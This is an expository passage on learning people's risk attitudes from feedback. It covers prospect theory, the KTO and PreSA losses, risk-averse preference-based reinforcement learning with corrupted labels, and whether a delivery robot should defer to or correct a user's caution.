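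Preferences based on regret can look like risk aversion. Suppose a risk-neutral evaluator with a collision weight of −300 compares a clip of the robot passing cleanly at 2% risk with a clip of it waiting. The pass has an expected reward of 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 300, or −2.08, so its regret is 2.08, while waiting has zero regret. At β = 1, the model predicts that the evaluator prefers the waiting clip 89% of the time, although the pass went well and saved four seconds. A learner that only scores outcomes would conclude that saving time is bad. A researcher who knows that it isn't might wrongly infer that the evaluator exaggerates small risks, when the evaluator in fact weighs the 2% risk accurately.

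Three comparisons can tell the explanations apart:

| Comparison | Judges outcomes and follows CPT | Judges decisions by expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass or bump, both at 2% risk | Prefers the clean pass | No preference |
| Clean pass at 2% risk or clean pass at 20% risk | No preference | Prefers the pass at 2% risk |
| Two gambles with no outcome shown, then the same gambles with the chances of both outcomes cut to a tenth | Preference may reverse | Preference stays the same |

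Both explanations can be true at once. Someone who judges decisions and also overweights small risks would prefer the safer pass in the second comparison and might reverse that preference in the third.

Knox and colleagues found that their model predicted people's choices better than the usual one, but they tested it in a grid world where each action had only one possible result, so their data can't show how people judge a reckless action that ends well. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. Researchers should therefore tell evaluators which to judge, and show them the odds when asking them to judge decisions.

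### A set of questions for the delivery robot

A questionnaire can vary outcomes and probabilities separately:

1. *Outcomes without chance.* "Which is worse, a bump or a delay of 60 seconds?" Changing the delay shows which certain delay is as bad as a bump.
2. *Outcomes at one fixed probability.* The trade-off questions about the broken lift show how the cost of a delay grows with its length. Together with the first set, they give the cost of a bump.
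3. *Probabilities with fixed outcomes.* The user compares a certain delay with a chance of a bump and otherwise a 16-second delay. Repeating this at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% gives the weight at each level.
4. *Gains against losses.* The user accepts or refuses an even chance of arriving 20 seconds early or 10 seconds late. Asking again when the robot is already 30 seconds ahead shows whether the reference point has moved. To calculate loss aversion, the learner also needs versions of the second and third sets in which the robot saves time.
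5. *Checks.* Questions that the learner has not trained on, such as pairs of gambles with both probabilities cut to a tenth, test whether the fitted model predicts new choices. Repeating some earlier questions measures how consistent the user is.

When the risk is very small, the outcome has to be worse for choices to tell Anna and Ben apart. At a 0.1% chance of a bump in the third set, Anna would accept a guaranteed delay of up to 16.1 seconds and Ben up to 17.6, a difference that few people could express reliably. If the accident were as bad as a 10,000-second delay, Anna's limit would be 26 seconds and Ben's 50.

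Every option in the third set includes a delay of at least 16 seconds. A user who starts to see that delay as normal will read "otherwise 16 seconds" as "otherwise nothing". The questions then have only one outcome that counts, and they again fail to distinguish Anna from Ben. Stating the promised delivery time in every question and mixing in questions with shorter delays should make this less likely.

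Five choices can narrow an answer from a 64-second range to a 2-second range if the user makes no mistakes. A dozen such answers would take 60 choices, which is reasonable to ask of participants in a paid study but not of someone who has just bought a robot. A designer could instead estimate the typical curves from a study and have the robot ask each owner a few questions from the second and third sets.

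## Prospect-theory losses and risk-averse objectives in training from preferences

A questionnaire like this one asks people about lotteries. People who give feedback for training language models usually judge finished answers instead, so their feedback reveals little about how they treat risk. Researchers have still used prospect theory and risk measures in this kind of training, but for other purposes. Some use the gain-loss function to shape the *training loss*, the quantity that training reduces. Others train a policy to avoid bad outcomes, without assuming anything new about the evaluator. Terms such as "loss aversion" and "risk-averse" then describe the loss or the policy, not the people who gave the feedback.

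### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a language model on answers that people have marked as good or bad. It needs no comparisons between answers and no separate reward model. The reward of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the *reference model*, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, its reward is log 20, or about 3.

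This definition comes from the usual training objective, which is expected reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for diverging from the reference model. The best policy under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β), where r* is the true reward. Taking logarithms shows that β times the log-ratio equals the true reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In a fully trained model, the log-ratio therefore ranks the answers to a prompt by true reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an earlier method that trains on pairs of answers, relies on the same result.

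KTO measures each reward relative to a reference point z₀, the average reward of the answers the model currently gives. Sampling new answers at every step would be slow, so KTO estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt with the answer to a different prompt in the same small batch. It averages the rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

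The value of an answer is then

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if people marked it as good

v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if people marked it as bad

where σ is the logistic function, β now sets how quickly the curve levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are weights. The loss is λ_D − v for a good answer and λ_U − v for a bad one. Suppose that β is 0.1, both weights are 1 and z₀ is 1. A good answer with a reward of 3 has a value of 0.55 and a loss of 0.45, while a bad answer with the same reward has a value of 0.45 and a loss of 0.55. Training reduces these losses by making the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

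KTO uses a logistic curve instead of the 1992 power function, which made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten away from the reference point, but the logistic curve also has a maximum and a minimum. At β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 50 above or below the reference point affects training nearly 40 times less than one at the reference point. KTO therefore almost ignores an answer that people marked as good if the model being trained is much less likely to give it than the reference model is. This helps if the label was a mistake, but it can stop the model from learning a difficult, correct answer.

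### Prospect theory without lotteries

Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting because people do not see the full range of answers a model might give. Annotators label one finished answer at a time, so they are not judging a lottery.

The corridor example shows how this omission affects a robot. Suppose the only training clips show the robot squeezing past, and people mark 98 clean passes as good and two bumps as bad. All 100 labels concern the same action, so the slope of the logistic curve is the same for each and cancels out. Training makes the action more likely whenever 98 λ_D is larger than 2 λ_U. With equal weights, the robot learns to squeeze past at any risk of a bump below 50%. If λ_U is 2.25 times λ_D, that limit is about 31%.

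The limit doesn't depend on how bad a bump is, because people can only mark it as bad, not how severe it is. If they also marked clean passes as bad for being reckless, the robot would become more cautious, but because of their labels, not the prospect-theory loss.

KTO also applies loss aversion differently from CPT. Whereas CPT multiplies every outcome below the reference point by λ, KTO sets the weight by label, so a good answer keeps the weight λ_D even when its reward is below z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the two versions agree if training eventually moves all good answers above the reference point and all bad ones below it. Until then, λ_D and λ_U only set how much good and bad examples count.

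The weights on good examples (λ_D) and bad examples (λ_U) are both 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. When the numbers of good and bad examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight on good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They chose this range because it worked on benchmarks, where producing good answers probably matters more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving bad examples more total weight than good ones.

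They did not fit the weights to annotators, and their tests show why the best training weights can't be treated as a measurement of people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a model trained with different values of λ_D, with λ_U fixed at 1.

| λ_D | λ_U / λ_D | School maths (GSM8K) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
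| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

The first row is closest to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25, and it has by far the lowest reasoning score. This is not evidence for or against loss aversion in the annotators. Ethayarajh and colleagues think a function estimated from gambles over money almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

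### What the KTO experiments found

The original experiments compared KTO with DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, most released in 2023. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against answers from the data set. When each method was the only training after pretraining, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant on two. The methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. On another model, switching from DPO to KTO raised its score on school maths problems from 40.0% to 53.5%.

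KTO also worked when good examples were scarce. After the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples and adjusted the weights, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO. These 2024 results established that good-or-bad labels could replace comparisons, but they are too old to show which method would work better on current models.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the success of methods that train from preferences partly to their resemblance to human biases. They define a class of *human-aware losses*, in which the value of an answer never falls as its reward rises relative to a reference point. The class includes DPO, with the rejected answer as the reference point, because the definition doesn't require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity.

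In their comparison, two human-aware methods, DPO and a simplified reinforcement learning method, did at least as well as two methods outside the class. The difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that the resemblance to human biases helped, because the comparison includes only two methods on each side and they also differ in other ways.

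Changes to KTO itself are more informative. Removing the reference point lowered the maths score from 53.5% to 49.5%. Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line lowered the maths score to 42.0% and the reasoning score from 52.6% to 6.1%. The curve clearly matters, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to psychology. With a straight line, training can reduce the loss without limit by making bad answers ever less likely, which could damage the model's other abilities.

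Ethayarajh and colleagues base their theoretical explanation for KTO's advantage on how it handles contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% prefer B. At β = 0.1, if the reference model gives B more than 58 times as often as A, the best policy under DPO still gives B more often. A KTO update with equal weights makes A more likely relative to B. This argument is about noise and disagreement, and it holds even without loss aversion. When the data contain little noise or disagreement, they expect DPO to work better.

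None of these benchmarks measures how a language model chooses between lotteries, so they don't show whether KTO makes a model more cautious. The form of the loss doesn't show this either. If annotators mark advice to take a sure $100 as bad and advice to gamble as good, KTO will make the model recommend the gamble, whatever positive weights the loss gives to good and bad examples.

To test whether a prospect-theory loss changes how a model chooses between lotteries, researchers would need to give the model the same set of lotteries before and after preference training, varying the wording and the order of the options. They would also need to train another copy on the same labels with a different loss, because the annotators' opinions about gambling could also change the model's choices.

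### Safety labels and task preferences

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts the KTO loss to simulated robots and cars. Its method, PreSA, learns from pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour. One label identifies the recording with the better task performance, and separate labels mark each recording as safe or unsafe.

PreSA scores a recording by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the reference policy. The reference point is the average score in the data. The logistic function turns the difference between a recording's score and this reference point into a number between 0 and 1, which Gong and colleagues interpret as the probability that the policy correctly classifies the recording as safe or unsafe. Training fits the task preferences with a regret-based model, like the one in the previous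 section, while requiring this probability to average at least δ.

The parameter δ controls safety by setting how well the policy should classify the recordings, so a value of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of trips will be safe. In a simulated drone task where a cost below 1 counts as safe, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and lowered the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54.

Most tests used labels computed from the simulators' true rewards and costs. The table compares average results on three groups of tasks. The second method first learns separate models of reward and cost. The third, Binary Alignment, is closer to plain KTO because it merges both kinds of feedback into one label, marking a recording as good only if it is both safe and preferred.

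| Tasks | PreSA: reward / cost | Separate models: reward / cost | Binary Alignment: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.10 / 0.82 |
| BulletGym | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.06 / 1.70 |
| MetaDrive | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 0.00 / 0.22 |

PreSA had the best balance of reward and safety, although it exceeded the cost limit in three of the ten SafetyGym tasks that Gong and colleagues list individually. Binary Alignment earned very little reward. Good-or-bad labels were enough for language models in the KTO experiments, but here a single label lost too much information about how well the robot did its task.

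Gong and colleagues also collected human feedback on two simulated driving tasks. Evaluators judged 85% of PreSA's trips safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on people's overall preferences. With 30 trips per task, that difference is about five trips out of 60, so it is only tentative evidence that separate safety labels help.

As in KTO, PreSA's weights depend on the numbers of safe and unsafe examples and on a setting that the researcher chooses, not on a model of anyone's attitude to risk. The simulator's labels depend on costs that occurred, so a car that narrowly missed a pedestrian without incurring a cost would count as safe. A person might label the same recording unsafe, but the method could not distinguish someone who was judging the near miss from someone who was exaggerating a small risk.

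### Risk-averse policies from ordinary comparisons

A designer can also keep the usual model of the evaluator and change what the policy maximises. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *RA-PbRL* and call it risk-aware preference-based reinforcement learning. In each episode, their algorithm runs two policies, and the evaluator chooses the better of the two finished trajectories. The probability of choosing one trajectory over the other is a known function of their difference in reward, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the whole trajectory.

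The risk attitude applies only to the policy's objective, and the evaluator only compares things that have already happened. The program ranks the possible total rewards from worst to best and averages them with weights that the designer chooses. One choice of weights gives CVaR, which here is the average of the worst fraction α of rewards.

These weights resemble the ranked decision weights of CPT, and a designer could in principle use a similar curve. However, the theory behind RA-PbRL limits how steep the curve can be, and the 1992 weighting function exceeds that limit because it becomes infinitely steep as the probability approaches zero.

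Zhao and colleagues study two ways of applying a risk measure to a sequence of decisions. A *static* objective applies it once, to the total reward of the trajectory, while a *nested* objective applies it at every step, to the value of what may happen next. Suppose the robot squeezes past people in two corridors, each with a 2% chance of a bump. As before, a clean pass scores 4 and a bump scores −100, and α is 2%.

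- **Nested:** the worst 2% of cases in each corridor are all bumps, so each corridor is worth −100 and the trip is worth −200.
- **Static:** the worst 2% of whole trips nearly all contain one bump and one clean pass, which together score −96. A few contain two bumps, so the average is about −98.

The nested objective values the trip as if the robot were certain to bump into someone in both corridors, though that would happen once in 2,500 trips. Its advantage is that a planner can work backwards one step at a time. A static objective is easier to interpret, but the best action under it may depend on what has already happened in the trip.

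A cautious objective also can't correct a reward that understates disasters. In the earlier example of learning from clips, random slips by evaluators made a bump look only 4.6 units worse than waiting, while a clean pass was 2.0 units better. A robot that optimizes only for the worst 10% of cases would value squeezing past at 0.2 × (−4.6) + 0.8 × 2.0, or about 0.7, and would still take the risk. With the scores of −100 and 4, the same objective makes the robot wait. Setting α below about 6.6% would also make the robot with the learned scores wait, but the designer would need to know that the learned reward was wrong.

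### Learning to be cautious

RA-PbRL has to learn both the reward function and the environment's transition probabilities. It keeps the candidates for each that are consistent with its data, and discards policies that can't be the best under any combination of these. It then runs the two remaining policies whose values could differ most, so that the next comparison is informative.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on *regret*, the total value the program loses while learning, compared with always using the best policy. For the static objective, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. For CVaR, the bound also grows as α shrinks, by a factor of up to 1/α. This makes sense because when the objective depends on the worst 5% of cases, the program has to learn about events it rarely sees.

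The nested objective can be harder to learn. Its bound also depends on the state that the agent reaches least often, because an error there can affect the value of every earlier step. If the agent reaches that state in 1% of episodes, this alone multiplies part of the bound by ten. Zhao and colleagues constructed difficult problems in which the dependence on rare states or features is unavoidable.

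The researchers tested RA-PbRL in a small simulated environment with four states, three actions and six steps, averaging over 50 trials for each setting. They also tested a version for continuous movements on a simulated running robot, using 10,000 comparisons in total. RA-PbRL had lower regret than the other methods, but the researchers measured regret by CVaR, which put one of them, which was risk-neutral, at a disadvantage. The preferences in the robot test came from the robot's actual rewards, so this test doesn't show how RA-PbRL would handle human feedback.

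### When some labels are wrong

Wrong labels can do more damage when a policy is trained to focus on rare bad outcomes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an adversary who can reverse up to C labels. In each episode, an evaluator compares the new trajectory once with a fixed reference trajectory. The policy maximises static CVaR. If that is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, an error about a trajectory in that group can count 20 times as much as in an ordinary average.

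Their program limits each comparison's influence before using its label. It gives a comparison less weight if a trajectory has a combination of features that the program has little information about, because a wrong label could then change the learned reward a lot. The evaluator is again an ordinary Bradley-Terry chooser, and the designer sets the policy's level of caution.

The regret bound has two main parts. The first comes from ordinary learning and grows with √(K/α), where K is the number of episodes. The second comes from the reversed labels and grows with C/α. At α = 5%, the first part is about 4.5 times as large as for a risk-neutral policy and the second is 20 times as large.

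The guarantee is most useful when the number of wrong labels stays small as the data grow. If evaluators misjudge 1% of trajectories, C is K/100, and the second part of the bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode may never disappear. An evaluator who consistently marks down lucky but reckless trajectories would cause this problem, because the program treats those answers as corruption rather than a different way of judging.

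In experiments on a two-step simulated task with α = 20% and 20 of 6,000 labels reversed, the version that adjusted the weights had an average total regret of about 2,600 to 2,700. A version that protected against corruption without adjusting the weights had a regret of about 5,400 to 5,500. The adjusted version did better in all ten paired trials under each of four kinds of attack.

A program that treated all labels as correct sometimes had lower regret than both. But when the adversary reversed 80 labels, the program's range of plausible rewards excluded the true reward in every trial. Ni and Lai therefore show that protection against bad labels can worsen ordinary performance, even when the guarantee requires that protection.

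### Preference games between language models

Some methods train language models without learning a reward, using a game in which two models answer the same prompt and each is optimized to give the answer people would prefer. The usual objective is the average probability of winning. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaced that average with a risk measure.

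Suppose an opponent gives ten answers equally often. Answer A beats each of them 60% of the time. Answer B beats nine of them 66% of the time and the tenth only 6% of the time. Both win 60% of the time on average, but a risk-averse player chooses A because it still wins 60% of the time against the worst tenth of opposing answers, while B wins 6%.

The uncertainty in this game is about which answer the opponent will give, not about what happens after a user follows the advice. The players' risk attitude is also separate from the annotators'. An annotator who enjoys gambling and one who avoids it could give the same preferences between finished answers, and their choices would then affect training in the same way.

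Training usually takes more compute when two players with different objectives need separate models. Horwitz and colleagues prove that one model playing against a copy of itself is enough for the risk measures they use, because these measures satisfy translation invariance, one of the four axioms for coherent risk measures. Training also estimates risk from a limited number of sampled answers, which introduces a systematic error, so Horwitz and colleagues add a correction that estimates this error during training. In a small numerical example with 15 samples at a time, the correction reduced the remaining squared error about 50-fold.

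They then trained language models on a data set labeled for both helpfulness and harm. In the tests, a language model judged which answer was better, and a separate model scored harmfulness. An answer won only if it was both preferred and safer. The table shows the percentage of wins on the worst eighth of prompts, with the reported error ranges. *Entropic risk* gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes.

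| Training objective | Random prompts | Helpfulness conflicts with safety | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic risk, setting 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic risk, setting 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
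| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

Horwitz and colleagues describe the result as robustness without a loss of average performance. The best risk-averse setting improved all four columns, but the other three settings were below the ordinary objective on both severe and mild harm. Each group had only 100 prompts, so each percentage is based on about a dozen prompts, and the error ranges overlap. The improvement on random prompts is promising, but these figures don't show that risk-averse training reliably helps.

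The main risk-averse objectives train the model with an emphasis on the opposing answers that are hardest to beat, while the test measures its performance on the prompts where it does worst. A model can improve against strong opposing answers without improving on difficult prompts, so CVaR training at 12.5% needn't give the best result on the worst 12.5% of prompts.

The same framework can apply a risk measure to groups of annotators, so that a model can't do well on average by ignoring a minority. This wouldn't make the model's advice cautious. If the group with the lowest win rate prefers bold financial advice, a risk-averse objective will push the model towards bolder answers.

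## Which risk attitude the system should act on

Even if a learner has correctly recovered both what a person values and how they treat risk, the designer still has to decide whether the robot should act on that risk attitude. Suppose the shortcut in the earlier example saves 10 seconds but has a 1% chance of a bump, which is as bad for the person as losing 300 seconds. The expected reward of the shortcut is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 300, or 6.9, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. For a person with the 1992 weights and λ = 2.25, its CPT value is 0.912 × 10 − 2.25 × 0.0397 × 300, or about −17.7, so the person would refuse it.

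An expected-utility learner settles this question without anyone making a deliberate choice. From the person's choices at 1% risk, it would infer that a bump is as bad as a delay of about 2,900 seconds, so the robot would not take the shortcut.

### Predicting caution and copying it

A robot that works beside a cautious person has to predict what they will do, so it has to model their risk attitude, including any mistakes in it. In the cup-stacking study, predicting which tower the partner would choose helped whether or not the choice was wise.

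A robot can also use its predictions to a person's disadvantage. Suppose a pedestrian in the corridor will step aside to avoid even a 1% chance of a bump. A robot that predicts this and cares only about its own expected reward will push ahead, because the pedestrian's caution makes pushing ahead safe. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, worry about a similar effect on a larger scale. If many AI agents take more risks than most people would, cautious people may have to do the same to keep up. Similarly, when traffic in Chicago moves 20 mph above the limit, as it sometimes does, cautious drivers have to speed too, because driving much slower than everyone else is dangerous.

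### The case for correction

Decision analysts have long faced the same problem as the robot. They ask a client about simple gambles, infer utilities from the answers, and recommend the option with the highest expected utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, point out that this procedure assumes expected utility twice, once to interpret the answers and once to find the best decision. Because people's answers violate the theory, the inferred utilities are biased. They propose using prospect theory to interpret the answers, while still using expected utility to make the recommendation.

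For example, an analyst gives the worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and asks a client two questions:

- What certain outcome would be as good as an even chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst? The client names an outcome M, so by the expected-utility formula its utility is 0.50.
- What chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, would be as good as having M for certain? The client says 70%, so by the same formula the utility of M is 0.70.

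CPT with the 1992 medians explains both answers with a single utility, if v is otherwise linear in utility. When the client names M, every outcome is a gain, so its utility is w⁺(0.5), or 0.42. When the client already has M and considers giving it up, M becomes the reference point. The client then balances a possible gain of 1 − u against a possible loss of u:

w⁺(0.7) · (1 − u) = 2.25 · w⁻(0.3) · u

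The two weights are 0.53 and 0.33, which again makes u equal to 0.42.

In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, corrections based on prospect theory removed the discrepancy between these two methods. Such discrepancies can be large. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt et al., 2007) cites a study in which the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 when calculated by expected utility. An analyst who leaves such numbers uncorrected isn't respecting the client's values, because the numbers depend partly on the method.

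The corrected utilities are more consistent in the experiment, which is a good reason to use them as measurements but doesn't show that the client should maximise expected utility. The corrections also rely on published estimates of probability weighting and loss aversion, which may be wrong for a particular client. The 2001 paper recommends the corrections for cases where the analyst can't hold an interactive session to correct the biases.

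A robot could hold a simple version of that session. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, an AI agent could tell the user how likely that outcome had been and ask whether they still want decisions like that one. If the person in the shortcut example says they regret treating the 1% chance as if it were 4%, the robot has a good reason to take the shortcut next time.

### The case for deference

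The person might instead say that they know the chance is 1% and still want the robot to wait. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this can be rational. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes rational decisions as having three components: utilities, probabilities and risk attitudes. Her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, ranks an option's outcomes from the worst, u₁, to the best, u_k:

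REU = u₁ + Σⱼ r(the chance of getting at least uⱼ) · (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁), for j from 2 to k

The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since the person is sure to get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. In *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), r must be continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25, so the person is cautious.

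For the shortcut, the worst outcome is −300 and the possible improvement is 310. With r(p) = p², the value is −300 + 0.9801 × 310, or 3.8, so this cautious person still takes it. To refuse, they would have to give the bump a weight of more than 3.2%. With r(p) = p⁴ they would refuse, but they would also give an even chance of an improvement a weight of only about 6%, which is extremely cautious. A curve that bends sharply only near p = 1 would justify the refusal with less caution at other probabilities. Buchak's theory therefore allows the person to refuse, but a general preference for safety isn't enough to explain the refusal.

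Some philosophers reply that no new theory is needed, because exposure to risk can be counted as part of the outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two travellers, Pat and Matt, who equally dislike waiting at airports and missing flights. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early. Perhaps Pat also dislikes the stress of having little time to spare, in which case her utilities should include that stress and she may be maximising expected utility after all. Even so, the robot would not be justified in ignoring her caution. If exposure to risk is itself bad for Pat, a robot that books a tight connection has done something bad for her even if she catches the flight.

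Another objection is that one risk function may not fit all of a person's decisions. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, accepts that Rabin's theorem is strong evidence against explaining plausible caution by curved utility alone, but discusses whether the same r applies to every decision. The 1992 experiment gives a reason to doubt that it does, since the students' valuations of rare losses barely predicted their valuations of likely ones. Buchak can answer that her theory is about rational choice and doesn't have to describe everyone's behaviour. But then a robot can't just fit r to a person's choices, because it also has to know which choices express an attitude the person would stand by.

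### Keeping some parts of CPT

The designer can keep some parts of the learned model and drop others. For the shortcut, the decision depends mainly on probability weighting:

| What the robot keeps besides the values | Value of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9 | Take it |
| Loss aversion | 3.2 | Take it |
| Probability weighting | −2.8 | Refuse |
| Both | −17.7 | Refuse |

Curvature is the part of a person's risk attitude that the system has the most reason to keep. If the tenth minute of a delay matters less to someone than the first, that is true even when the delay is certain, and ignoring it would misrepresent what they value. The designer should still measure curvature with a method such as the trade-off questions, because a curve fitted to choices between gambles may partly reflect probability weighting.

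Loss aversion is harder to defend when only the description has changed, as in the 1979 questions with identical final amounts. A robot that kept this loss aversion could become bolder or more cautious just because a company changed the delivery time on its screen. But some losses do hurt people more than equal gains help them, for instance when someone has planned their afternoon around the promised time. A designer could show the person both descriptions and keep the difference in their choices only if they still endorse it.

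Probability weighting can reflect a mistake about the odds, an attitude to bad outcomes, or both. Caution alone can't explain the choices of a person who follows the 1992 curve, because the curve gives extra weight to rare wins as well as rare losses. Yet according to a review of Buchak's book, *Risk and Rationality*, her risk functions can mix risk-averse and risk-seeking segments, so her theory doesn't exclude such a person. The designer could restate the risk as ten bumps in a thousand trips and ask again. If the answer changes, the designer has some evidence that the first answer rested on a misunderstanding, although the new wording could introduce its own bias.

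### Deciding on someone else's behalf

How far the robot should defer to a person's risk attitude also depends on its job. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish *proxy agents*, which represent a particular user and should copy that user's risk attitude, from *off-the-shelf tools*, whose risk attitude the developer sets or limits. A delivery robot is closer to a tool. An assistant that sends emails in someone's name is a proxy, and it would misrepresent a careful person if it made reckless promises.

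Pension plans already offer tools of this kind. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's comparison of model portfolios, in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to about $390,000 by 2014 in the conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in the aggressive one. The largest loss was 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one. Investors can choose between these results without knowing anything about utility functions. The maker of a delivery robot could likewise publish, for each setting, the average delay and the number of bumps per thousand trips.

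When the designer doesn't know the user's risk attitude, Buchak proposes assuming the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the seatbelts and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client deprives the client of a chance at a higher income, and treating that as less harmful than exposing the client to losses already assumes risk aversion. The objection has more force for savings than for seatbelts, where a person who goes without one risks injury to save a few minutes.

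Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubt that a developer can learn a precise risk attitude from hypothetical lotteries, because the fitted parameters change with the stakes, the probabilities and the context. They think people's general descriptions of their own risk attitudes are more reliable, and suggest sorting users into broad types. But in the study of shopping during the pandemic, a risk questionnaire did not predict which paths people chose. A robot maker who wants broad types should therefore base them on questions about the robot's own task.

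### One trip and a thousand trips

A person who refuses to take a gamble once may accept it many times over. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would decline one flip but be more willing to accept a hundred, which together win $12,500 on average.

The same happens with the shortcut. The figures in the table hold if bumps on different trips are independent and the person judges the total time saved or lost, counting each bump as 300 seconds.

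| Number of trips | Expected total | Chance of a net loss | CPT value of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 1% | −17.7 |
| 10 | 69 | 9.6% | −24 |
| 100 | 690 | 1.8% | about 520 |
| 1,000 | 6,900 | less than 1 in 100 million | about 6,600 |

Over ten trips, a single bump outweighs the time saved on the other nine, so the person still refuses. Over a thousand trips, they would lose overall only if they had at least 33 bumps, and the average is ten, so they accept with the same CPT parameters that made them refuse a single trip. But if the robot asks before each trip and the person judges each one separately, they will refuse every time and give up almost two hours over the thousand trips.

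Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses this effect to argue that the right risk attitude depends on whom the machine is acting for. In one example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Thoma thinks a human coordinator can choose the certain rescue without being irrational or immoral. But a designer settles many such choices at once. Over a hundred independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma therefore finds it unreasonably cautious for a designer to choose the certain rescue every time.

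Thoma doesn't conclude that designers should always decide. If machines act for individual users, they should sometimes be risk-averse, even though the combined results will almost certainly be worse. If they act for designers or regulators, they should be risk-neutral, but users will then live with choices they would not have made, in matters where reasonable people disagree. She also thinks this difference makes it harder for the two groups to share responsibility, since a decision that one group can justify may look wrong from the other's position.

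The conflict is milder for the delivery robot. Thoma notes that users who face a risky decision very often may themselves have reason to be risk-neutral each time. An owner whose robot makes a thousand trips is in that position, at least for lost time. The conflict remains for rare, high-stakes decisions, which no single user will repeat often enough for the results to average out.

Repetition also helps only if the risks are largely independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the robot has a faulty sensor, which would make it bump into someone on every trip. The expected total for a thousand trips is still 6,900, but the chance of a large net loss remains 1%, so the person has the same reason to refuse a thousand trips as to refuse one. A fleet that runs the same software could easily have faults of this kind.

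### Risks to bystanders

The thousand trips look excellent for the owner, but they include about ten bumps, in which pedestrians get hurt. The 300-second figure measures how much the *owner* minds a bump. Pedestrians might give a very different figure, and nobody has asked them. Correcting the owner's probability weights doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves the owner's values in place.

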